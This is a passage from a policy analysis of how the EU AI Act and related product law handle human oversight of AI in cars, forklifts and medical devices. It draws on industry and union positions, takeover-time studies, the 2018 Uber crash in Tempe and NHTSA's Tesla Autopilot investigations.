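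The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the machinery act by early December 2026. In August, Ståhl and Romani wrote that the Commission had launched a proposal, but they described no text and called for a timetable with concrete milestones. Pressure to simplify the rules has continued. According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), the EU's special envoy for industrial AI presented a blueprint on 30 November that includes simplified rules among four ways to speed up progress. Preserving human agency is one of the blueprint's principles, and the Commission has promised to review the recommendations.

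### A narrower "safety component"

The omnibus also changed the definition that determines which AI can be high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property; the old definition left the term undefined. The provider sets that purpose, for instance through its instructions and sales material.

A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI that serves solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Software that plans a forklift's route to save battery power would normally fall outside the definition. The next paragraph brings back any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Adaptive cruise control, for example, would not be excluded just because a carmaker may sell it as a comfort feature, since a car that fails to slow down behind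 a queue can kill someone.

The narrowing is therefore modest for the functions most likely to injure people. Emergency braking still meets the definition on both grounds, because its purpose is to prevent collisions and its failure can cause one. Ståhl and Romani are more worried that a further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. The change may have a larger effect on AI that endangers only property, because the paragraph limiting the exclusion mentions health and safety but not property. An optimisation program that drops pallets in an empty warehouse might now be excluded.

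Under another addition, an outside assessment no longer makes the AI in a product high-risk if the product needs that assessment only because of other kinds of risk, such as radio interference from a connected device's transmitter.

### Testing on real roads and in real warehouses

The new Article 60a lets member states allow companies to test high-risk AI in Section B products under real conditions before sale. A state that does so must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before putting it into effect, and require the company to agree on a testing plan with the responsible authority. The tests must still comply with the law that governs the product.

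These tests are meant to check whether a system conforms to Articles 8 to 15. A carmaker could therefore test a system against the human oversight requirement even though vehicle law does not yet contain it. The results could help the Commission write vehicle rules, particularly if the test measures whether drivers notice failures as well as how well the software drives.

The framework must include most of the safeguards that Article 60 sets for real-world tests of other high-risk AI, including effective oversight of the test by suitably qualified people. The required safeguards do not include Article 60's last condition, that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The recitals do not explain the omission. A likely reason is that nobody can reverse a braking or steering action once a vehicle has carried it out. If so, this is one place where lawmakers adapted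 an oversight rule to fast physical systems, though only for testing.

For Section B products, the Act's main provisions on regulatory sandboxes apply only to the extent that the product law has already integrated the high-risk requirements. Forklift makers lost the sandbox option when machinery moved to Section B, and they will regain it once the delegated act is in place.

### Products that stay in Section A

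Makers of Section A products will have to comply with Article 14 itself, unless the Commission adopts a delegated act under Article 2(13) to relax it where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission can relax Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 in this way, but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent overseers even if the Commission limited what a device's manufacturer had to build in. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to such an act, and can extend that period by another three.

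The start date of 2 August 2028 also has a large exception for existing models. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A device launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

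Medical devices may soon move from Section A to Section B as well. The Commission proposed this in December 2025, in a separate revision of medical-device law. *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, an article by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that speakers at the society's conference in Barcelona wanted a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products.

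The table assumes that the AI in each product is high-risk and that medical devices remain in Section A.

| Product | Oversight duty in December 2026 | What comes next, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Car with driver assistance | None under the AI Act; vehicle and traffic law determine who must supervise | No fixed date; since 27 July 2026, the Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes relevant vehicle rules |
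| Forklift with AI braking | None under the AI Act; the 2006 machinery directive applies | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027; added requirements reflecting Article 14 by 2 August 2028; no equivalent of Article 26 for the warehouse company |
| Medical device with AI | None yet under Articles 14 and 26; medical-device law applies | Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2028, for new or significantly redesigned models; the Commission may limit Article 14 in an act due by 2 August 2027 |

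## Why do manufacturers want oversight before approval, and what do critics answer?

The Commission has not yet written the oversight rules for AI in machinery, and it must consider Article 14 when it next writes rules for AI in vehicles. Manufacturers' objections to Article 14 could therefore still shape the law. The car industry set out its objections in two position papers before the AI Act was final.

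### What the car industry asked for

CLEPA, which represents more than 3,000 companies that supply vehicle parts, published *Artificial Intelligence* in December 2020 in response to the Commission's White Paper on AI. The Commission proposed the Act four months later. CLEPA accepted the principle of human oversight but argued that nobody can oversee every decision of an automated vehicle, because the vehicle makes most of them in real time. It wanted oversight of these vehicles to be "conceived as an ex-ante verification of the logic of the decision-making".

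Regulators would define formal rules of behaviour, and examiners would check the vehicle against them during conformity assessment. CLEPA pointed to five rules the Commission and member states had written in 2019. Under these rules, an automated vehicle should keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, be cautious where its view is blocked, leave others time and space when it moves sideways, take care over right of way, and avoid any accident it can safely avoid without causing another.

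Someone has to turn such rules into numbers before an examiner can apply them. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian until the car is 12 metres away, the software takes half a second to react, and the car then brakes at 8 m/s². The car can stop in time only if it passes the van at about 37 km/h or less. An examiner could check on a test track whether the car keeps to that speed. People chose the 12 metres and the half second, and they assumed a dry road. Much of the human judgement in this kind of oversight consists of such choices, and a bad one would affect every car of the type.

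In its July 2023 paper *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the German car industry association (VDA) warned that the draft Article 14 could obstruct emergency braking. It also objected to applying the article to systems at Level 3 and above, which carmakers design so that nobody has to watch the road constantly. It wanted lawmakers either to limit the article to basic requirements and specify how it applied to such systems, or to add an opening clause allowing different rules for a particular sector or use. The draft already excluded vehicles from the Act's direct scope, but the association expected the requirements to reach them through type-approval law.

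The final Article 14 has no opening clause, but it ties oversight measures to a system's autonomy and context. The separate treatment of Section B products also gives vehicle law much of the flexibility that VDA wanted.

In May 2023 a UN working group on vehicle rules also discussed a related industry paper, CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). An expert from OICA, the carmakers' international organisation, argued that existing UN regulations still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it. An expert from the UN's telecommunications agency praised the paper for describing good practice in developing, testing, freezing and deploying software. Freezing the software is important for ex-ante verification because test results are only reliable for the version tested.

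Later statements dealt more with duplication. CLEPA's *Driving AI adoption in automotive* (2025) called on the EU not to duplicate vehicle law through the AI Act. The *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) from DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation" and gave machinery makers that use AI for safety functions as an example. CECIMO, an association of machine-tool makers, made the same complaint in its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*.

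### Did anyone ask for oversight in training alone?

Neither association proposed in its position paper that human oversight take place only during training. Both wanted the law to regulate training less. CLEPA thought manufacturers should choose their own training and validation data, and should have a specific duty only to test on sufficiently broad data. VDA wanted to turn several of the data requirements in Article 10 into recommendations.

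Regulating a product's performance and leaving the method to its maker is reasonable, but if the law also requires little supervision in use, almost everything depends on the examination before approval. VDA itself expected testing organisations to struggle to find the resources to test AI in vehicles adequately, and suggested that independent inspection bodies within companies could do some of the work. That might relieve the shortage, but it would also bring inspectors closer to the people whose work they check.

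More recent evidence on companies' views comes from Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned this white paper, and the German AI Association supported it. The researchers held 15 interviews with companies and civil-society groups in September and October 2025, followed by a workshop with 15 participants. They describe human oversight as a recurring concern, but few of the quotations are about it, either in the white paper or in the full study that Hacker and colleagues published in November 2025:

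- Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, called human oversight the only "really new" element of the Act. Her remark appears in both documents.
- The online bank N26, in the full study, wanted lawmakers to add the oversight requirements to existing banking rules so that it would not have to follow two overlapping sets.
- An unnamed AI company, also in the full study, complained that Europeans want a human in the loop "because it sounds good". It was talking about software that rates employees' performance, where a delay of a few minutes would hurt nobody.

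Hacker and colleagues also quote BMW in the full study. The carmaker asked whether the AI Act would make a brake assistant safer or whether the extra rules would only create uncertainty. It worried that lawmakers might copy the Act's requirements into type approval without adapting them to vehicles. None of these companies asked to confine oversight to training. The study included too few interviews to show how common any of these views is among manufacturers.

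The white paper proposes moving most Section A products to Section B. Each sector would then have until 2 August 2028 to update its own law, and Hacker and colleagues expected these updates to deal mainly with human oversight. If a sector missed the deadline, the AI Act would apply directly to its products again. The 2026 omnibus moved only machinery and did not include this fallback. If the Commission is late, the gap will therefore last longer, and Article 14 will not apply to forklifts again as it would have under the white paper's plan.

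### Speed

The industry's best argument is that some decisions have to be made too quickly for a person to take part. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. Its braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* is its deceleration. At 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, that is 13.9²/16, or about 12 metres.

If the car must wait 1.5 seconds for a person to confirm the decision before it brakes, it travels another 21 metres without slowing. The table shows what happens to a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead.

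| Wait for confirmation | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | Car stops about 8 m short |
| 0.5 seconds | 6.9 m | Car stops about 1 m short |
| 1 second | 13.9 m | Car hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | 20.8 m | Car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, before braking begins |

The longest wait that still lets the car stop is just under 0.6 seconds. In that time a person would have to notice the request, look at the road, judge the situation and press a button. The real margin is smaller because the software takes time to detect the pedestrian and the brakes take time to build up force.

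This rules out any design in which the car must wait for a person to approve emergency braking, or wait to see whether someone vetoes it. A car that brakes immediately and lets the driver cancel loses no distance to waiting, although cancelling can itself be dangerous.

Other forms of oversight do not require a person to react in a split second. An operator can stop using a forklift that keeps braking for shadows. A supervisor who notices fog building up on a driverless shuttle's route has minutes to take the shuttle out of service. A log can run alongside the braking software without delaying it. CLEPA wrote that vehicles take "most" decisions in real time, which leaves some slower decisions that a person could handle.

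The industry also relies on driver supervision when it suits its case. In the same paper, CLEPA argued that low levels of driving automation should be exempt from the strictest rules because the driver keeps primary control. This makes sense only if the driver can notice and correct the system's mistakes, which many studies of attention have tested. A carmaker can argue that a person is too slow to supervise emergency braking but able to supervise lane keeping. However, it has to make the case for each function separately, and it cannot use the argument about emergency braking to justify a general exemption.

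### Could oversight defeat the safety function?

VDA also raised the concern that human supervision could interfere with emergency braking and cause serious accidents. With most machines, stopping is the safe response. If someone presses the stop button on a driverless forklift, it is less likely to run anyone over. But if someone stops emergency braking software, the vehicle keeps moving.

A driver who is startled when the car brakes by itself may press the accelerator. If the car treats this as an instruction to cancel the braking, it may hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have missed. But if the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard on a motorway, the car may be hit from behind, and the driver has good reason to cancel.

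Engineers therefore have to decide how firmly or for how long the driver must press to override the car. Making this too easy weakens the protection, but making it too hard leaves the driver unable to override a false alarm. Nobody can make that choice during the emergency, so the argument supports careful oversight during development, but it doesn't show that the driver should have no control. Article 14 requires that overseers be given these abilities only as appropriate and proportionate, which leaves room for a control that a startled driver is unlikely to operate by accident.

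VDA also asked whether "oversight" meant that a person must watch the system, or whether a technical aid such as a warning lamp would be enough. If a lamp shows that dirt has blocked the camera, the driver can slow down and leave a longer gap, which reduces the risk without anyone interfering in a braking decision. But a lamp would not be enough for a fault that the driver can do nothing about, or for a truck with nobody on board.

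The objection about Levels 3 and 4 is right that requiring continuous watching would defeat the purpose of a motorway system that lets the driver read a book. However, Article 14 does not clearly require continuous watching, and people still have a role in these systems. At Level 3 the driver must respond to a transition demand. At Level 4 a remote operator can take a vehicle out of service, and a passenger may be able to ask it to pull over. A broad opening clause could have exempted manufacturers from making any of this possible. The more modest request, that lawmakers specify what oversight means for each kind of system, is much better justified.

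### Software that nobody can fully follow

People cannot always follow an AI system's reasoning, and VDA concluded that they cannot always monitor the system either. But a forklift operator who sees a colleague ahead and feels that the truck isn't slowing down knows enough to brake.

Opacity causes more trouble when the overseer has no independent view. Suppose a forklift refuses to move because its software has detected a person behind a rack, and the operator sees nobody. The software may have picked up a foot the operator cannot see, or mistaken a coat for a person. Unless the forklift shows what the software detected and where, the operator can only guess. The manufacturer could help by displaying the camera image with the detected shape marked, even if nobody can explain how the software found it.

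The same opacity affects the check before approval. If the engineers cannot follow how a system reaches its decisions, an outside examiner cannot directly verify the "logic of the decision-making" either. CLEPA proposed testing the system's behaviour instead. It argued that, with robust tests before sale, manufacturers must show that a driving system's decisions were right but have less need to explain why it made them. It pointed out that conventional programs can run to millions of lines, and that companies can validate complex systems through systematic tests without necessarily reading the code.

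The comparison is fair for testing but works less well for repairs. If a conventional program fails to detect kneeling people, an engineer can look for the faulty instruction. A trained network usually has no single instruction to correct, so engineers may have to add pictures of kneeling people to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat the earlier tests in case the new version has become worse at something else.

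CLEPA therefore proposed checking how the vehicle behaves in selected situations. The association believed that performance measures could provide enough coverage with a limited number of traffic scenarios. But when nobody can follow the system's reasoning, it is harder to predict what it will do in situations that fall between the tested ones. Opacity is also a reason, then, to keep monitoring the system after approval.

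### Duplication

CLEPA asked lawmakers to put the AI requirements for vehicles into the existing type-approval system, arguing that a second set of procedures would cost more and might conflict with the first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the omnibus to have little immediate effect on vehicles, since the Act already leaves them to type-approval law.

This is a good argument for having one authority examine everything together, but it is much less help in deciding which requirements that authority should apply. A technical service could check a car's brakes, the fault warning for its emergency braking and the driver's means of cancelling that braking on the same day, for the same approval.

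Soeder's remark to the researchers also weakens the duplication argument on oversight. If human oversight is the one new element in the AI Act, dropping it does not remove a duplicate. But she was speaking about medical products, and cars may be different. VDA noted that the law already requires human supervision of driver assistance, so a second rule requiring the driver to pay attention would add little. An automated driving system that needs no driver has less existing supervision to duplicate.

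For machinery, the two sides disagree about what the existing law contains. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Machinery Regulation already includes safety requirements for autonomous and AI-driven machines, and adding more rules creates needless complexity. Ståhl and Romani write that the regulation currently has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the Act. The regulation does require a notified body to assess self-evolving safety components. But unlike the Act, it doesn't list in detail what an overseer must be able to do, so the trade unions' description is more accurate for human oversight.

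Civil-society groups suspect that the aim is to weaken the rules. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that simplification is often "a cover for dismantling regulation". This is hard to confirm for machinery until the Commission adopts its delegated act, when it will be easy to check which parts of Article 14, if any, the new text leaves out.

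### The trade unions' forklift

Ståhl and Romani argue the European Trade Union Confederation's case with an imagined near miss. An experienced forklift driver has recently learned to operate a truck with AI-based emergency braking. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the driver brakes just in time. No warning explains the failure, and no record shows whether the cause was the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself.

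The confederation therefore demands that workers and their safety representatives know the system has been tested properly and performs reliably in real working conditions. It also demands that investigators be able to trace failures and that effective human oversight remain possible.

The story is invented, so it is not evidence of how often such failures happen, but it describes a situation that the speed argument does not cover. The driver was watching the same aisle, had a brake pedal that worked independently of the AI, and was not asked to approve or veto the software's decision. This kind of in-use oversight does not slow the automatic system, but it depends on the driver still looking ahead.

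### Conditions that testing missed

Approval tests cover the situations that engineers and examiners thought of, but a warehouse can change after the truck arrives. The company may install taller racks, wrap its pallets in reflective film or take on temporary staff who wear dark coats. The software may handle these changes well, but the approval tests may not have shown that it would.

Some companies made a similar point when they criticised the AI Act's fixed risk categories. They told Hacker and colleagues that an AI system's effects depend heavily on where and how people use it, and that a developer cannot reliably assess this beforehand. If developers cannot foresee the conditions of use well enough to classify a system, they probably cannot foresee them well enough to make later oversight unnecessary.

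Jungheinrich, a German forklift manufacturer, said in the same study that a provider of AI it obtains from others cannot give it all the information, because the provider doesn't know what the deployer will use the system for. A warehouse company is in a similar position with the manufacturer of its trucks, which knows the software but not the company's building or shift patterns.

Manufacturers can reply that they keep monitoring and updating their products after approval. CLEPA recommended monitoring in use for systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from feedback on its successes and failures. This was meant to show that performance does not fall over the vehicle's lifetime, so the association did not think that every check should happen before sale. But an update can only follow once someone has noticed and reported the fault, and until then the people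 in the aisle depend on the driver.

### Tracing the cause of a failure

To find out what went wrong in the unions' example, an investigator would need at least the camera image, the software's output, the commands sent to the brakes and the software version. If the image is black, the camera probably failed. If the image clearly shows the colleague but the software did not report a person, the fault lies in the detection, and engineers can check whether the training pictures included similar cases. If the software reported a person and the truck kept going, the problem lies somewhere between the software and the brakes.

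CLEPA accepted that opaque software could make the cause of an accident hard to find and correct. It thought investigators could work out the cause afterwards from the training data, the results of scenario tests and the event data recorders in vehicles. Investigators can use the training data only if manufacturers keep it, and elsewhere in the paper CLEPA complained about the effort of cataloguing and storing it.

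Event data recorders save information such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. This information can show that a car did not brake, but generally not what its camera captured. The unions' example involved no crash, so a recorder triggered only by an impact would have saved nothing.

The Machinery Regulation will help with part of this from January 2027. Besides the log of software versions, it requires some machines with self-evolving control systems to record data on safety-related decisions. A manufacturer may argue that its truck doesn't have to record this data because the software stopped learning before sale, so the dispute over the meaning of "self-evolving" could also determine what data an investigator finds.

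Recording every shift in full would create a different problem because it would also record the workers. The manufacturer could reduce this problem by storing only the few seconds around each emergency stop, including stops where the driver braked hard and the software did nothing. This would capture the near miss in the example while recording very little else.

### Who bears the blame?

Ståhl and Romani also demand that accountability for new risks at work stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, and not pass to workers. They want human oversight to remain possible as well, but the two demands can conflict, because once a company has named the driver as the overseer, it becomes easier to blame the driver for an accident. A driver who had half a second to react could be accused of failing to intervene.

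The demands are compatible if responsibility depends on what a person could realistically do. A driver who ignores a clear warning for an hour has had time, information and a working control, while one whose truck gives no sign that its detection has failed has had none of these. The manufacturer's design choices largely determine which situation the driver is in.

In 2020, CLEPA considered the existing liability law adequate, opposed a special liability regime for AI and urged great caution about reversing the burden of proof. It also argued that neither the producer nor the operator should be liable if someone used an AI application outside its specified purpose. A forklift manufacturer could try to use this principle by stating in the manual that drivers must never rely on the automatic braking. But drivers will come to rely on a system that nearly always works, and the Machinery Regulation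 requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse.

An example from VDA shows how blame can move towards the user. An in-car voice assistant malfunctions and talks nonsense, the driver is distracted by arguing with it, and the car swerves into oncoming traffic. The association reasoned that the assistant should not count as a safety component, because the driver's reaction was an essential part of the cause. Few people would call a voice assistant a safety component, but the same reasoning could excuse a confusing warning tone on a forklift, since a tone injures people only through the operator's reaction. Preventing such reactions is one of the main purposes of a rule on oversight in use.

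The law has become somewhat more favourable to injured people since 2020. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and allows courts to presume a defect in some technically complex cases. As Hacker and colleagues explain, it also covers defects that arise after sale while the manufacturer still controls the product. But liability law generally compensates for harm that has already happened. The colleague in the unions' example was unhurt and would probably have no claim, even though the same fault might injure someone the following week.

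Hacker and colleagues propose removing the AI Act's monitoring duty for deployers where it repeats what liability law requires. They doubt that a deployer always knows more about a system than its provider does, which fits the unions' wish to place responsibility with the manufacturer. But they acknowledge that no public authority enforces liability law. The unions include deployers in their demand because the warehouse company sets the driving targets, decides how much training each driver gets, and chooses whether to keep a truck running after a driver has reported that its braking failed.

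## How well do people supervise vehicles and machines in use?

In an emergency, even an attentive person may have too little time to help. Crash investigators have also found cases where a person had several seconds to prevent a collision but was looking elsewhere. Driver assistance depends on a person paying attention, and so would a driverless forklift whose manufacturer relied on a supervisor to watch it.

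### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must usually watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

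Watching is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

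Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An operator who used to control a plant smoothly may overcorrect after months of only watching it. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. The International Transport Forum lists the deskilling of vehicle operators among the challenges of automated transport.

The operator also needs to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to prepare this way.

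Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for this loss of attention, in which people check a system too little, typically because it rarely fails. It is closely related to automation bias, the overreliance that Article 14 mentions by name. A complacent forklift driver doesn't look down the aisle, while one with automation bias may look, see an unclear shape, and decide it can't be a person because the truck hasn't braked.

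The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) summarises research that found complacency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring. People were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed. If a forklift's software had to brake for 50 people a week and missed one in 10,000, its driver would see a miss about once every four years. The correct braking in between would suggest to the driver that watching was unnecessary.

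Improving the software can therefore make the person a worse backup. The combination may still be safer, because the person has fewer failures to catch. But a manufacturer calculating the risk cannot assume that the person will catch the same share of failures as before.

### How quickly drivers take back control

Most experiments on this question put people in a driving simulator, let the car drive itself, and then present a hazard or a request to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from the request or hazard until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 98 metres.

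Average takeover times in individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this spread comes from how much time the experimenters gave drivers. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. Zhang and colleagues found a mean of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. A long takeover time can therefore mean that the driver first checked the mirrors and adjusted the seat, as a careful driver should when there is time.

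The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause and effect:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing no other task* | 1.19 seconds slower |
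| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Handheld devices slowed drivers' takeovers much more than a video on the dashboard did. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before steering, and Zhang and colleagues recommended banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover could occur.

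Real drivers probably do worse than these figures suggest. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many participants had practised, while a driver on the road may go months without a takeover. The averages also exclude people who never reacted, and only five studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues could not test whether people respond more slowly after a long period of automated driving, because many studies did not report how long it had lasted. This leaves open Bainbridge's main concern, the loss of attention over time.

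The average response time is also a poor basis for deciding how much warning a car should give. If half the drivers respond within two and a half seconds and a few need ten, the slowest drivers will have most of the crashes. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer, but they warned against using their results to set a safe warning time. Earlier reviews they cite judged that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver and that ten seconds seemed to be enough.

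### How well they drive afterwards

Several of the studies counted a driver as having taken over once they had turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either within a second and still swerve into a car in the next lane, so these actions mark only the start of a takeover.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane position and moderately more crashes afterwards. Reacting quickly may not cause the crashes, because a sudden hazard forces people to hurry and is also dangerous in itself. Even so, a manufacturer cannot show that its takeovers are safe just by showing that they are fast.

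The two reviews disagree about the effects of urgency and traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when there was surrounding traffic. The later review found that drivers took over more slowly after urgent requests and faster in heavy traffic. The studies may have defined these conditions differently. Both reviews found that a request helps drivers respond sooner and that drivers take longer when they have more time.

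For Level 3 cars, which let the driver stop watching the road, this research supports giving an early, audible request to take over and testing how people drive for some time afterwards. It applies less to driver assistance, where the driver is supposed to notice the danger without a request. Zhang and colleagues also left out studies that required participants to keep a hand on the wheel, as some driver assistance systems do. Crash investigations give better evidence about drivers using driver assistance.

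### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system. One employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake.

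NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected an object but did not identify it as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognised that a collision was imminent, then suppressed braking for one second |
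| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The operator's phone was streaming a video throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode since her training, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

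The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Two seconds is slightly less than the average of 2.25 seconds in urgent experiments. But an operator watching the road with a foot above the brake should be faster than a distracted participant, and even late braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

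The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash cannot show how much complacency contributed, since she also broke a company rule by using her phone. But the pattern fits the research. She looked away repeatedly, and on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road she looked down for 26.5 seconds without consequence.

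Uber's system relied on the operator in emergencies, but its alert came far too late for anyone to act on it. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, leaving one person to watch the road and make notes on a tablet. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against their complacency among the contributing factors.

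Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. With the braking on and no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, a British test centre also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy or slow down significantly.

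The case therefore supports part of the manufacturers' argument, because automatic braking could have worked where the human backup failed. It also shows the danger of relying only on a person in the driver's seat to protect against a known weakness. Uber trained its operators to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk but did not design its software to account for them.

### The Autopilot investigation

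Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated it between August 2021 and April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) records that the agency reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

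NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the timing. In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

| Time visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

So in more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, well above the average takeover time in the experiments. But in 82 percent of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

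Fortune (2022) reported an earlier NHTSA finding that many of the drivers had their hands on the steering wheel, as Tesla's engagement checks required, and still took no action. People can hold the wheel without paying attention, just as they can keep the written log Bainbridge described.

NHTSA put much of the blame on the design. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the systems the agency tested from other makers let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency thought this discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. It also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, and it concluded that the system seemed very capable but did little to check that drivers were paying attention.

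In another 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. The speed control stayed on, so the car kept going with nobody steering. The override worked, but the driver didn't know they had used it. A rule that requires only a way to override the system would not address this problem, but Article 14 would, because it requires that overseers can understand and monitor the system.

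People can also cause harm by overriding a system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the board's finding that a driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The German car industry's concern about human interference is therefore realistic, although one crash doesn't show how often overrides harm people compared with helping them.

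NHTSA's figures have a similar limit because the agency studied crashes. If a driver noticed a stopped fire engine and braked in time, the event wasn't in the data. NHTSA also warned that Tesla doesn't learn of every crash, because it mostly receives data from those severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police. The investigation shows how supervision fails, but not how often it fails per kilometre or whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

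### The recall and what followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars equipped with Autopilot and changed the software. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, the changes included extra checks on drivers who used the steering function away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly didn't pay attention would lose access to that function.

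On the day it closed its investigation in April 2024, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and mentions concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. The crash count does not show whether the update failed, because that also depends on the distance driven. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it, which makes it a weak protection against inattention.

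Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or about 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Reaching so many cars is a big advantage of software updates over mechanical repairs. However, the figure measures how many cars received the new warnings, not whether drivers now watch the road more.

NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which still requires the driver's supervision. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes how the system may fail to recognise when poor visibility has degraded it and to warn the driver. The agency moved this inquiry to a more advanced stage in March 2026. NHTSA wrote that in some crashes the system did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver early enough to react. In each of these crashes, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never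 detected it.

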